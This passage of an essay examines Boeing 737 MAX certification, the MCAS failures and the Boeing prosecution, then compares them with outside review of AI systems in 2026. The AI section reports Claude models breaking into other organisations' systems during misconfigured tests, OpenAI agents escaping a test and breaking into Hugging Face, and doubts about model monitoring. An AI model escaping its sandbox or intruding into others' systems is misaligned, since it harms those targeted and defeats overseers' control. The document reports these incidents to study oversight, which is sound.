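One is for the agency to update the Changed Product Rule to better address new technology and exceptions for older designs. Congress had also told the FAA to begin revising its rules on design changes by the end of 2022, so that its staff would judge a change as part of the whole aircraft. This matters because the FAA approved two more versions of the 1967 design in the months after June 2026.

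The other open recommendation is for the Aircraft Evaluation Group to document its approvals and flight tests, and for its training boards to have clearer guidance. This is much easier than rewriting the Changed Product Rule, so the failure to finish it is harder to excuse.

The FAA told a House committee that Congress later extended several of the Act's provisions and added annual training for unit members. In July 2025 the Congressional Research Service (2025) still listed the FAA's progress on required changes among the issues that Congress might examine.

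### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two Boeing technical pilots had deceived the Aircraft Evaluation Group about MCAS. The charge therefore concerned pilot training, not Boeing's safety assessment or the work of its unit members.

The Justice Department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to a deferred prosecution agreement. Boeing admitted the facts and agreed to pay about $2.5 billion: $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines, $500 million for a fund for the victims' families, and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. The department said that the misconduct had not been widespread and that senior managers had not facilitated it. The families objected that prosecutors had negotiated without them, and in 2022 Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that the people killed were legally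 victims of the crime.

Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737, was the only person to stand trial, on fraud charges in Texas in March 2022. Prosecutors relied heavily on messages from November 2016 in which Forkner described MCAS behaving unexpectedly in a simulator and said he had unknowingly lied to regulators. Two months after those messages, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's report, he reminded an FAA employee to leave MCAS out of the training board's draft report.

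Forkner's lawyers argued that the messages were about a faulty simulator, that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the changes to MCAS, and that he was a scapegoat. The jury acquitted him after less than two hours. The verdict meant that prosecutors had not proved their case against him beyond reasonable doubt. It did not contradict Boeing's earlier admission that the company had not given the FAA's training staff a full account of MCAS.

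In May 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement by failing to set up and enforce an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing disputed this, but in July it agreed to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million, spend at least $455 million on safety and compliance, and accept an independent monitor for three years. Judge O'Connor rejected the deal that December. He objected to the role of diversity policy in choosing the monitor and to how little say the court would have over the monitor's work.

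In May 2025 the department changed course and made a new agreement that let Boeing avoid prosecution. In return, Boeing would pay or invest about $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million more for the families, and hire a compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor. O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, writing that he did not think dismissal served the public interest but that he lacked the authority to refuse on that ground. Some families asked a federal appeals court to overturn the dismissal, and at the start of 2026 Boeing had no criminal conviction over the MAX.

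The prosecution led Boeing to make a formal admission and pay a large sum, but the company never went to trial. The families wanted a trial partly because it might have examined how widely Boeing's managers knew about MCAS. By settling, the Justice Department avoided the risk of losing, which was real after Forkner's acquittal.

### The door plug and the expert panel

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX soon after it left Portland, Oregon. Boeing had delivered the aircraft two months earlier, according to the Department of Transportation OIG (2024). Nobody died. The NTSB found that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel for a repair and closed it without recording the work.

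The FAA took back the power to perform final checks on the MAX from Boeing in 2019, so an FAA inspector, not a Boeing unit member, would have issued this aircraft's airworthiness certificate. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) reports that Boeing lost the power after the door-plug accident, but the FAA's own dates show that it happened before. Neither an FAA nor a Boeing inspector could have seen the missing bolts behind the wall of a finished cabin, so the delegation of final checks does not explain the accident.

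The FAA later sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024, as Fortune (2025) reported. In one case, the FAA said, a Boeing employee pressed an ODA unit member to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards. If that is right, pressure on unit members continued after Congress had outlawed interference. It would also mean that the member judged the aircraft correctly, which suggests that a delegated check can work if the person making it can refuse approval.

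An expert panel that Congress created in the 2020 Act reported in February 2024. Its 24 members came from the FAA, NASA, airlines, unions and other companies with ODAs. The panel found that Boeing's reorganisation of its ODA had given managers fewer opportunities to interfere with unit members or retaliate against them, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions on pay and layoffs. The panel also found a gap between what senior managers said about safety and what other employees experienced, and some employees doubted that Boeing's confidential reporting system would protect them.

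The panel's conclusion that things had improved but that retaliation was still possible deserves some weight. The panel had begun its work before the door-plug accident, so it was not simply reacting to the news. Its recommendations also required broad agreement, with the support of 18 members needed for each.

### Boeing issues certificates again

The FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years from June 2025. On 29 September, it let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (FAA, 2025). Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternating weeks.

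This arrangement let the FAA compare its inspectors' findings with those of Boeing's inspectors. The aircraft came from the same factories in the same period, so both groups should have encountered similar numbers of defects. If Boeing's inspectors had been more lenient, they would have been expected to report fewer. After eight months, the FAA found the two sets of production-quality findings comparable and restored Boeing's authority for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026.

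Comparing Boeing's work with the FAA's in alternating weeks was a sensible design, and it gave much better evidence than Boeing's assurances. But the FAA's announcement gave no numbers, so outsiders cannot tell how large a difference the agency would have accepted. Boeing's staff also knew that the FAA was comparing their work with its own. Comparable findings show only that the two groups noticed about as much as each other, and both could have missed the same defects, such as missing bolts behind a panel.

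The FAA's best argument for the change is that handing back the final check frees its inspectors to watch important stages of assembly, look for trends and see whether employees can report problems without fear. The door-plug accident supports this argument, because an inspector on the factory floor had a better chance of catching the missing bolts than one who saw the finished aircraft. The benefit depends on the FAA moving its inspectors to that work and keeping them there.

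The restored power covers individual aircraft, and the July decision gave Boeing's unit members no new authority to approve designs. Boeing's ODA still does some delegated design work, under limits Congress set in 2020, and that work matters more for preventing another MCAS than the authority over individual aircraft.

### The MAX 7, the MAX 10 and the rest of the fleet

The FAA approved the smallest MAX, the MAX 7, on 3 August 2026. It first required Boeing to update the flight-control software, improve the cockpit alerts and redesign the engine anti-ice system, which could overheat, according to ABC News' *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026).

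The FAA approved the MAX 10, the largest MAX variant, on 20 October. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, reports that the programme included nearly 1,000 test flights and that the MAX 10 was the first commercial aircraft to go through the full requirements of the 2020 Act. Boeing once expected to deliver the first MAX 10 in 2023 but now expects to deliver it in 2027, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). Technical problems caused some of the delay, so its length does not show how much stricter the FAA has become.

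The Act had also banned the FAA from approving new airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after 2022, which would have excluded both models. Congress exempted them that December, on condition that Boeing and the airlines add other protections across the MAX fleet. Supporters of the exemption argued that pilots who move between MAX models should find the same alerts in each, while opponents objected that Boeing had already avoided the newer alerting standard on the original MAX by citing the cost of compliance.

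The MAX 10's approval started the deadlines for those protections. From October 2027, no new 737 can receive an airworthiness certificate without an enhanced angle-of-attack system and better crew alerts. Airlines have until October 2029 to update the MAX aircraft already in service. The changes must address false angle-of-attack readings and let pilots silence false stall and overspeed warnings. In 2020, foreign regulators asked for a way to silence the stick shaker, but some MAX crews may not have a purpose-built one until 2029, nine years after the FAA let the aircraft fly again.

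## When a certificate justifies reliance

The FAA approved two more versions of the 737 MAX in 2026. Few of their passengers will read a certification document, and few could judge one. Their reason for boarding rests on a good argument about institutions, but that argument depends on premises that a user can rarely check, and most of those premises were false for MCAS.

### The argument for relying on an institution

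People's plans need more information than anyone can gather and verify alone, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* observes. For a system as complex as an airliner, the argument runs like this:

1. Users have to rely on more complex systems than they can examine, and most lack the expertise to examine even one.
2. An institution can examine a system for them, because it has specialists, time and a legal right to see the maker's data.
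3. The institution's verdict depends on what it finds, so it would probably refuse to approve an unsafe system.
4. The verdict covers the system that users will actually meet, including anything the system needs them to do.
5. If later evidence counts against the system, the institution will limit or withdraw its approval.
6. Therefore, users who cannot examine a system do better to rely on the institution's verdict than on their own impression.

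The conclusion is modest. An approved system may still be unsafe, and the argument claims only that the user has no better guide.

Users who rely on a certificate still face a hard judgement, because they have to decide whether the institution that issued it deserves their reliance. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) accepts that this problem has no complete solution. Auditors check accounts, but somebody has to check the auditors, and at some point people must trust without a guarantee. Judging the institution is still worthwhile, because passengers can find out whether a regulator ever turns an applicant down or lets outsiders examine its work, even though they cannot find out how flight software handles a bad sensor.

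### The premises that failed

Users' own limits were much as the argument assumes. No airline pilot could have worked out the logic of MCAS from the cockpit.

The FAA had the legal right to examine MCAS and had engineers who could have understood it. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the agency wasn't involved enough, and didn't know enough about MCAS, to independently judge Boeing's proposed certification work on the system.

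The approval depended even less on whether the final system was safe, because the safety analysis described an earlier, milder version of MCAS. Gates, Miletich and colleagues at the *Seattle Times* put the stabilizer's full nose-down movement at just under 5 degrees. The analysis gave MCAS a limit of about an eighth of that, but the certified version could use about half of it in one activation. Some signatures were also almost useless as evidence to people relying on them because, the newspaper reported, managers sometimes signed documents themselves or handed the review back to Boeing when FAA specialists ran out of time.

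The approval also did not cover the pilots' role. Boeing relied on pilots to stop a false activation of MCAS but left the system out of their manuals.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA left the approval in place while Boeing rewrote the software, although the agency's own staff expected more accidents. CNN (2019) reported that a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots at the November 2018 meeting that the changes might come in as little as six weeks, but that the company did not want to hurry. The second crash came four months later, before the new software was ready.

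Pilots and passengers acted reasonably in relying on the certificate in October 2018, because they had no sign that anything was wrong with it. But the certificate was much weaker evidence that the aircraft was safe than it appeared to be.

### Reliance on a system that pilots did not know about

Research on automation describes what pilots need to adjust their reliance well during a flight. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as the behaviour that may follow from it. Too much trust leads to misuse of automation, and too little leads to disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted its navigation system too much and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after the system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Operators at some paper mills trusted automation too little and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

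Besides calibration, Lee and See use resolution and specificity to describe how well trust fits a system. Resolution is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes. With poor resolution, a large drop in capability causes only a small drop in trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function at a particular moment, or only to the whole system over the long run.

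Lee and See's "Trust in Automation: Designing for Appropriate Reliance" describes three kinds of information that support appropriate trust: the automation's performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers built it for. Before November 2018, most MAX pilots had none of this information about MCAS.

With working sensors, MCAS almost never activated in airline flying, so a pilot who had flown the MAX for a year without trouble had learned nothing about its performance. The manuals did not describe its process. Knowing its purpose might have helped most, because a pilot who knew that MCAS was for unusually high angles of attack would have had reason to ask why the trim wheel was spinning in an ordinary climb. Without that knowledge, pilots could judge the trim system only as a whole, which Lee and See call low functional specificity.

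Experience on older 737s could make matters worse. On those aircraft, pulling back on the control column stopped automatic nose-down trim. Timberg, Gregg and Halsey (2018), in *Pilots 'completely in the dark' on 737 control override lack*, reported that Boeing had not prominently warned pilots that the MAX lacked this override. Bergstra and Burgess (2019), in *A Promise Theoretic Account of the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm Affair*, add that the older flight manual already told pilots to use the cutout switches. But pulling the column also worked, so nobody noticed that MAX pilots needed training to unlearn the habit. Accurate knowledge of what the column did on the 737 NG would therefore have misled a pilot on the MAX.

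In *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the engineering ethicists Herkert, Borenstein and Miller apply the idea of calibration to these accidents. Pilots who trust automation too little may add risk by intervening, and pilots who trust it too much may notice a problem too late to act. The paper says that pilots' ignorance of MCAS complicated this balance. That seems too mild, because pilots who didn't know about MCAS could not trust it too much or too little before it first activated. Once it did, they could only react to what the trim was doing, as the crew of Lion Air 043 did.

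Herkert and colleagues compare MCAS with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose makers had replaced hardware safety locks with software. Its user manual did not explain how the software might fail, so operators did not know how to respond to certain errors. Six patients received massive overdoses, and some died. The Therac-25 at least showed its operators error messages, whereas MAX pilots saw a moving trim wheel and alarms that pointed to other problems.

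### Four conditions for a certificate

The failed premises suggest what a certificate needs if it is to give users a good reason to rely on a system:

1. The checker examines the system as shipped.
2. The check is independent of the maker's assumptions.
3. Users learn what they must do if the system fails.
4. Later evidence can withdraw the approval.

These conditions take the checker's competence for granted, and a certificate can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

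Certifiers examining the system as shipped cannot repeat every test after every change, because certifying a large aircraft takes about five years and the design changes throughout. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended adding feedback paths to the process, so that a design change would reopen the work on compliance, safety and human factors that it affected. Somebody would still have to decide which changes matter, but any sensible rule would include a fourfold increase in how far software can move the stabilizer.

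A checker can work for the manufacturer and still test its assumptions independently. A company employee who times ordinary airline pilots has independently checked the four-second reaction time in the manufacturer's analysis, but a government engineer who copies that figure has not. Who pays the checker still matters, because it affects whether they look for problems and what happens if they find any.

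Ethicists disagree about how to secure this kind of independence. Herkert and colleagues want stronger internal channels for complaints and engineering courses that teach moral courage, meaning the courage to act on one's convictions. Dekker, Layson and Woods (2022), in *Repentance as Rebuke*, reply that if engineers need courage just to question and test a design, the organisation has already failed. Users have good reason to agree, since they cannot know whether a brave engineer worked on their aircraft. A certificate should not depend on courage, although courage may still save lives when the organisation fails.

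An aircraft maker needs to tell passengers very little about what they must do, but it needs to tell pilots a great deal. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that a system that normally works without any pilot involvement may still need a pilot to step in when it fails. The maker therefore has to consider failures as well as normal operation when deciding what belongs in the manual.

Withdrawing an approval requires people who watch for new evidence and have the authority to act on it. The international team asked the FAA to review how it analyses risk and imposes temporary measures after a fatal accident, and to share what it learns with other countries as fully as possible. Fuller sharing would have mattered to Ethiopian Airlines, which in late 2018 had the FAA's instructions but not the agency's estimate of future crashes.

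### What an independent check is worth

Simple arithmetic shows how much the reliability of a certificate depends on the quality of the check behind it. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how many aircraft designs are unsafe or how many of those the FAA catches.

Suppose that 5 per cent of designs are unsafe and that reviewers never reject a safe one. One review catches 80 per cent of the unsafe designs. Another repeats the maker's analysis, including its mistakes, and catches 10 per cent. Out of 1,000 designs:

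| | Independent review | Review that repeats the maker's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe designs submitted | 50 | 50 |
| Unsafe designs caught | 40 | 5 |
| Designs approved | 960 | 995 |
| Unsafe designs approved | 10 | 45 |
| Unsafe share of approved designs | about 1% | about 4.5% |

If a share *u* of designs is unsafe and the review catches a share *c* of those, the unsafe share of approved designs is *u*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *uc*).

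With no review, the user's risk would be 5 per cent. The repeated analysis lowers it by about half a percentage point and the independent review by almost four, although the two certificates look the same to anyone who was not involved.

A second approval also adds little assurance if it relies on the first. Suppose another regulator reviews the 960 designs that passed the independent review. If it is equally good and fully independent, it will catch 8 of the remaining 10 unsafe designs, leaving 2 in 952, or about 0.2 per cent. If it mostly accepts the first reviewer's reasoning, it will leave nearly all 10 in service. This is why approvals of the MAX by many countries gave less extra assurance than their number suggests.

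The share of unsafe designs also depends on the makers. If only 1 design in 1,000 were unsafe before review, even the weak review would leave fewer than 1 in 1,000. Users would be quite safe, but mainly because of the makers' care, with the certificate adding very little. A long record of safe flying is therefore reassuring about an industry, but it cannot show how much the regulator contributed.

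The example also shows how an early crash should affect confidence. Suppose that 20 per cent of unsafe designs have a fatal crash in their first two years, and 1 per cent of safe ones do, from causes such as bad weather or maintenance mistakes. After the independent review, about 2 unsafe and 9.5 safe designs would crash, so a design that crashed would have about a 17 per cent chance of being unsafe. After the weak review, about 9 unsafe and 9.5 safe designs would crash, and the chance would be about 49 per cent. In both cases the crash raises the chance that the design is unsafe at least tenfold, which is a strong reason to reconsider the approval, and a stronger one if the original check relied on the maker's own analysis.

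### Confidence and evidence

A regulator can have the public's confidence without deserving it. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill argues that trust is valuable to those who give it only when they place it well, which requires evidence of honesty, competence and reliability. Opinion polls do not provide that evidence. In a 2007 poll, 90 per cent of British respondents said they trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18 per cent said the same of journalists, but these figures do not help a patient decide which doctor to believe. A full aircraft does not show that passengers trust its regulator, either. O'Neill pointed out in her 2002 lectures that people's actions are poor evidence of trust when they have little choice.

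In her account, audits and similar checks are meant to make institutions perform better and to give non-experts usable evidence about whom to trust. A check can improve performance but still fail to help non-experts judge whom to trust if the evidence is too complicated for them to use.

In *The Sanction of Authority* (2021), the computing researchers Knowles and Richards argue that ordinary people encounter too many AI systems, often without realising it, to judge each one. People need assurance from expert auditors who have the power to enforce rules. Companies that certify themselves cannot provide that assurance, because the public would then depend on each company's goodwill.

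According to a model from sociology, people trust an institution when its signs have a clear meaning, its members face visible penalties for breaking its norms, and someone has the power to impose those penalties. Hospital patients, for example, take a white coat as the sign of a doctor.

American aviation had nearly all of this before the MAX crashes: published rules, expert staff, penalties, and a certificate that the whole world recognised. Public confidence was high, and for MCAS it was misplaced. The model therefore explains how an institution wins trust better than it shows when the institution deserves that trust. Knowles and Richards partly allow for this by saying that certification should represent a genuine audit. Asking for evidence, as O'Neill demands, is a way to find out whether it does.

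The two positions are closer than they look, because members of the public have varying degrees of expertise. Few passengers would have read a published summary of the MCAS hazard assessment, but pilots' unions, airline engineers and foreign regulators would have, and any of them might have challenged the four-second assumption. Passengers could then have relied on an assessment that several groups with different interests had been able to test.

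Bergstra and Burgess approach the problem by asking who promised what to whom, and who knew about it. They use Promise Theory, a method developed for computer networks, which describes a system as a set of agents that make promises and judge whether others keep them. Two of the promises that they attribute to Boeing matter most here:

| Promise | Made to | Who else knew |
|---|---|---|
| The MAX flies like the 737 NG, and pilots can switch between them without simulator training | Airline managers | Pilots |
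| MCAS handles the aerodynamic differences, and pilots need not know it exists | The FAA | Selected Boeing engineers and FAA specialists |

Pilots accepted the promise that the MAX would fly like its predecessor without knowing that this depended on MCAS. The table's entries are the analysts' reconstructions from public information, not Boeing's words, and some details are wrong. For example, they describe MCAS as working with the flaps down, when it needed them up. The table is useful mainly because it clearly shows what pilots did not know.

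Under the theory, no agent can make a promise on another's behalf, because it does not control what the other knows or can do. In its safety assessment, Boeing in effect promised the FAA that pilots would respond within seconds. Pilots had never made that promise and did not know anyone was relying on it.

### Would disclosure have overloaded pilots?

Boeing defended leaving MCAS out of the manuals mainly by citing the risk of overloading pilots. CBS News obtained a recording of the November 2018 meeting, in which Boeing's Mike Sinnett told pilots that they might see such a failure once in a million miles and that the company tried "not to overload the crews with information that's unnecessary". The Daily Beast's *Boeing Withheld Information on 737 Model From Pilots*, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, cites an unnamed senior official who similarly spoke of not overwhelming average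 pilots.

The worry is serious. O'Neill describes medical consent forms so complicated that patients sign them without understanding them. The forms protect the hospital from lawsuits but tell the patient very little. Knowles and Richards go further and argue that explaining to the public how an AI system works can reduce trust, because it suggests that people have to understand the system to be safe. They point out that computer users do not worry about the chips inside their machines. Boeing thought of MCAS in much the same way.

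But a computer chip's user does not have to act within four seconds of the chip failing. Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to stop a false activation, so by the company's own reasoning they had to be able to recognise one. One of the pilots at the meeting made the same point to Sinnett, saying that pilots were the last line of defence and needed the knowledge.

Rarity is a poor reason for leaving a failure out of what pilots are taught. Pilots practise engine failures on take-off, although most will never have one. Sinnett's figure of a million miles was clearly loose, but at 450 miles an hour it is only about 2,200 hours, roughly a year's flying for one airliner. A failure that frequent would happen hundreds of times a year in a large fleet. The real failure was far rarer, but the decision to include it should depend on whether a pilot who meets it has to act quickly to survive.

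The overload argument can also be circular. Bergstra and Burgess reconstruct Boeing's case for not telling pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, which is that pilots who did not know about MCAS would have no use for the information. To the extent that this is true, it is because Boeing had already left MCAS out of what it told pilots. A manufacturer could defend a long series of omissions this way, since each one makes the next look sensible.

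Pilots did not need much text either. The essential points fit into fewer than 50 words: "With the flaps up and the autopilot off, software may trim the nose down if one sensor reads too high. If the sensor is wrong, this will start again five seconds after you stop trimming. Trim until the column feels light, then move the switches to CUTOUT." Flight 302 showed that pilots may also need to practise this, which requires money and simulator time but does not add to their reading.

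Boeing's records from 2013 suggest that cost also influenced the decision. *Boeing Debate On 737 MAX Manual "More Intense Than Usual"* (2018), a news summary by the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, reports, citing unnamed *Wall Street Journal* sources, that people inside Boeing argued unusually hard over the manual and that there was a strong effort to keep training to the minimum.

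*The Ethical Failures Behind the Boeing Disasters* (2019), an essay on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, tentatively concludes that Boeing's engineers and managers may have violated at least three ethical principles. According to Herkert and colleagues, one of these was informed consent. Informed consent requires much more than a warning, and it is too demanding a standard for passengers because nobody can explain an airliner's software to everyone who boards. O'Neill also argues that consent cannot replace trust, since people must already trust whoever explains the risks to them. Herkert and colleagues offer a more practical standard, that Boeing had at least to tell airlines and pilots about significant design changes.

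A manufacturer that saves money by keeping training short should not decide alone which changes are significant. In a letter to colleagues, DeFazio and Larsen, who led the House investigation, pointed out that Boeing had told the FAA that MCAS worked only far outside normal flight, but it activated within the normal range on both accident flights. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended a documented process for deciding what goes into each manual. With such a process, an FAA official could check whether the manual tells pilots everything they are assumed to know in the safety assessment.

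## Self-assessment and outside review of AI systems in 2026

Most AI developers rely on self-assessment, meaning that they judge whether their own systems meet a standard and no outside body has to agree. The person who judges whether a new model is safe enough usually answers only to the company. Boeing's unit members, by contrast, made findings for the FAA, which could take back the work it had delegated.

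### Who checks AI systems

The European Union has the most detailed AI law. Its AI Act of 2024 puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, marks exams or decides who gets credit. For most of these uses, the provider follows a procedure called internal control, in which it checks its own quality management and technical documents against the Act. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product, without having to show the documents to an outside body first.

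The Act also requires makers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, to have them assessed by a notified body (an outside organisation designated by a national authority), unless they have fully applied standards that the EU recognises. An AI safety component in an already regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through that product's usual assessment, which often involves a notified body.

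Neither route is compulsory yet. An amendment to the Act moved the deadline for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, largely because the technical standards were not ready. Under separate rules, the makers of the most capable general-purpose models must already evaluate their own models and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

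California's frontier AI law, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. They must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to use any. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million, the same maximum Congress set in 2020 for aircraft makers that break its disclosure rules.

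Outside review of the most capable models therefore depends mainly on agreements with their developers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates such models, ran a pilot in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger from AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) inside those companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went further in October, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have much the same access as employees. It also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as other evaluators.

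Several proposals would require outside checks by law. Australia's government plans to create a regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks by the country's AI Safety Institute. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that governments license private regulators and require developers to hire one.

Anthropic has also circulated its own bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates called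 the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) found it stronger than another bill, the Frontier Act, in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than no law at all.

| Arrangement | Who judges the system | Can an outsider stop its release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU internal control | The provider | No, though authorities can act later |
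| EU third-party route | A notified body | Yes, by refusing a certificate |
| California's law | The developer | No |
| Anthropic's agreement with METR | Anthropic, with METR reviewing | No |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators without a licence | Only the government, through a court |

### Checking the version in use

A certificate should cover the system as shipped. The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but under internal control the provider first judges whether a change is substantial. Boeing's engineers thought a fourfold increase in how far MCAS could move the stabilizer did not require a new safety assessment. An AI provider could reason the same way about an updated model.

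Voluntary reviews have trouble keeping up with releases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the company's models as of 15 July, before it released Claude Opus 5. METR reviewed the section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and published its review on 20 October, 97 days after the cut-off. That is fast by the standards of aircraft certification but slow for a company that releases several models a year.

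The Anthropic report covered a model that the company was using only internally. This matters because some incidents disclosed in 2026 involved versions that no customer could use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released products. A check of the released product would not have covered any of these cases. Whoever checks an AI system needs to examine it as it is used, including in the developer's own tests and offices.

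### What METR could see and what it could publish

Independence from the maker's assumptions is easier to judge, because METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times and published its disagreements.

| METR's review | What it had to work with | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Published in May, on automated research in the February report | The report and some non-public material | Risk very low, but Anthropic's evidence did not establish it |
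| 20 October, on misalignment in the August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report only | Risk probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
| 5 November, on automated research in the August report | The internal version and extensive other data | Risk low, but the models may have crossed an early-warning threshold |

METR (2026) found that a staff survey about model use was too small and too coarse to support Anthropic's argument, and that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". Based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. It agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. If an FAA engineer had examined Boeing's assumed four-second pilot reaction time in the same way, they might have asked for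 a study of real pilots.

The October review was narrower. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but they thought this was mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. That reason gets weaker as models become more capable. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

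Jurkovic and colleagues read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, and thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have overestimated the monitoring. The FAA had been in a similar position with its summary of the MCAS hazard assessment. In Anthropic's case, however, outsiders had read the fuller version and could warn the public, though they could not share the examples.

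More access did not bring more publishable evidence. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since helping competitors build stronger models could be dangerous, but a company protecting its commercial position would want the same redactions. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

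Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes an estimate that was redacted from Anthropic's public report, which called the speed-up from AI significant but less than double. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was slightly under two. The company thought the true figure was probably lower, but that one above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better. Anthropic's public wording and Boeing's description of MCAS as an addition to the Speed Trim System were both accurate, but they made the matter look more settled or familiar than it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

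*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority.

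The published disagreements count against the broadest version of this criticism, because a captive evaluator would be unlikely to tell readers that the company's evidence was inadequate. The point about authority is much harder to answer, because METR can publish an unwelcome conclusion but cannot delay a model's release or force Anthropic to hand over a document.

Preparing for outside review can reveal problems before the review begins. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for security incidents and found three. It found a fourth only after it began assembling transcripts for METR in August and noticed a set that the search had missed.

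### Staff who talk to evaluators

An evaluator inside a company depends on employees willing to explain what the documents leave out. Boeing's internal procedures made such contact with the FAA difficult, and many unit members reported pressure from the company. A dispute at OpenAI raised the same problem in October 2026.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over what it called a "breach of trust", according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

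The researchers believe that OpenAI put its corporate interests before safety. Korbak wrote that he was told he had been dismissed over how he communicated with METR, but said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. The three wrote in a letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They feared that OpenAI's internal and external statements about the dismissals would discourage open disagreement about safety.

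ABC News reports no further details from OpenAI about what the three had done. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can ask an employee to speak to an evaluator and still forbid certain disclosures. Whoever is right, cautious colleagues will say less if they cannot tell which conversations with METR could get them fired.

Since 2020, neither Boeing nor the FAA has been allowed to stop unit members from talking to FAA staff. California's law protects employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to certain people within the company, but it doesn't cover reports to METR, which is a private body. An agreement that promises an evaluator access to staff therefore needs to set out what staff may tell the evaluator, and who decides when the company and the evaluator disagree.

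### Telling the people who have to act

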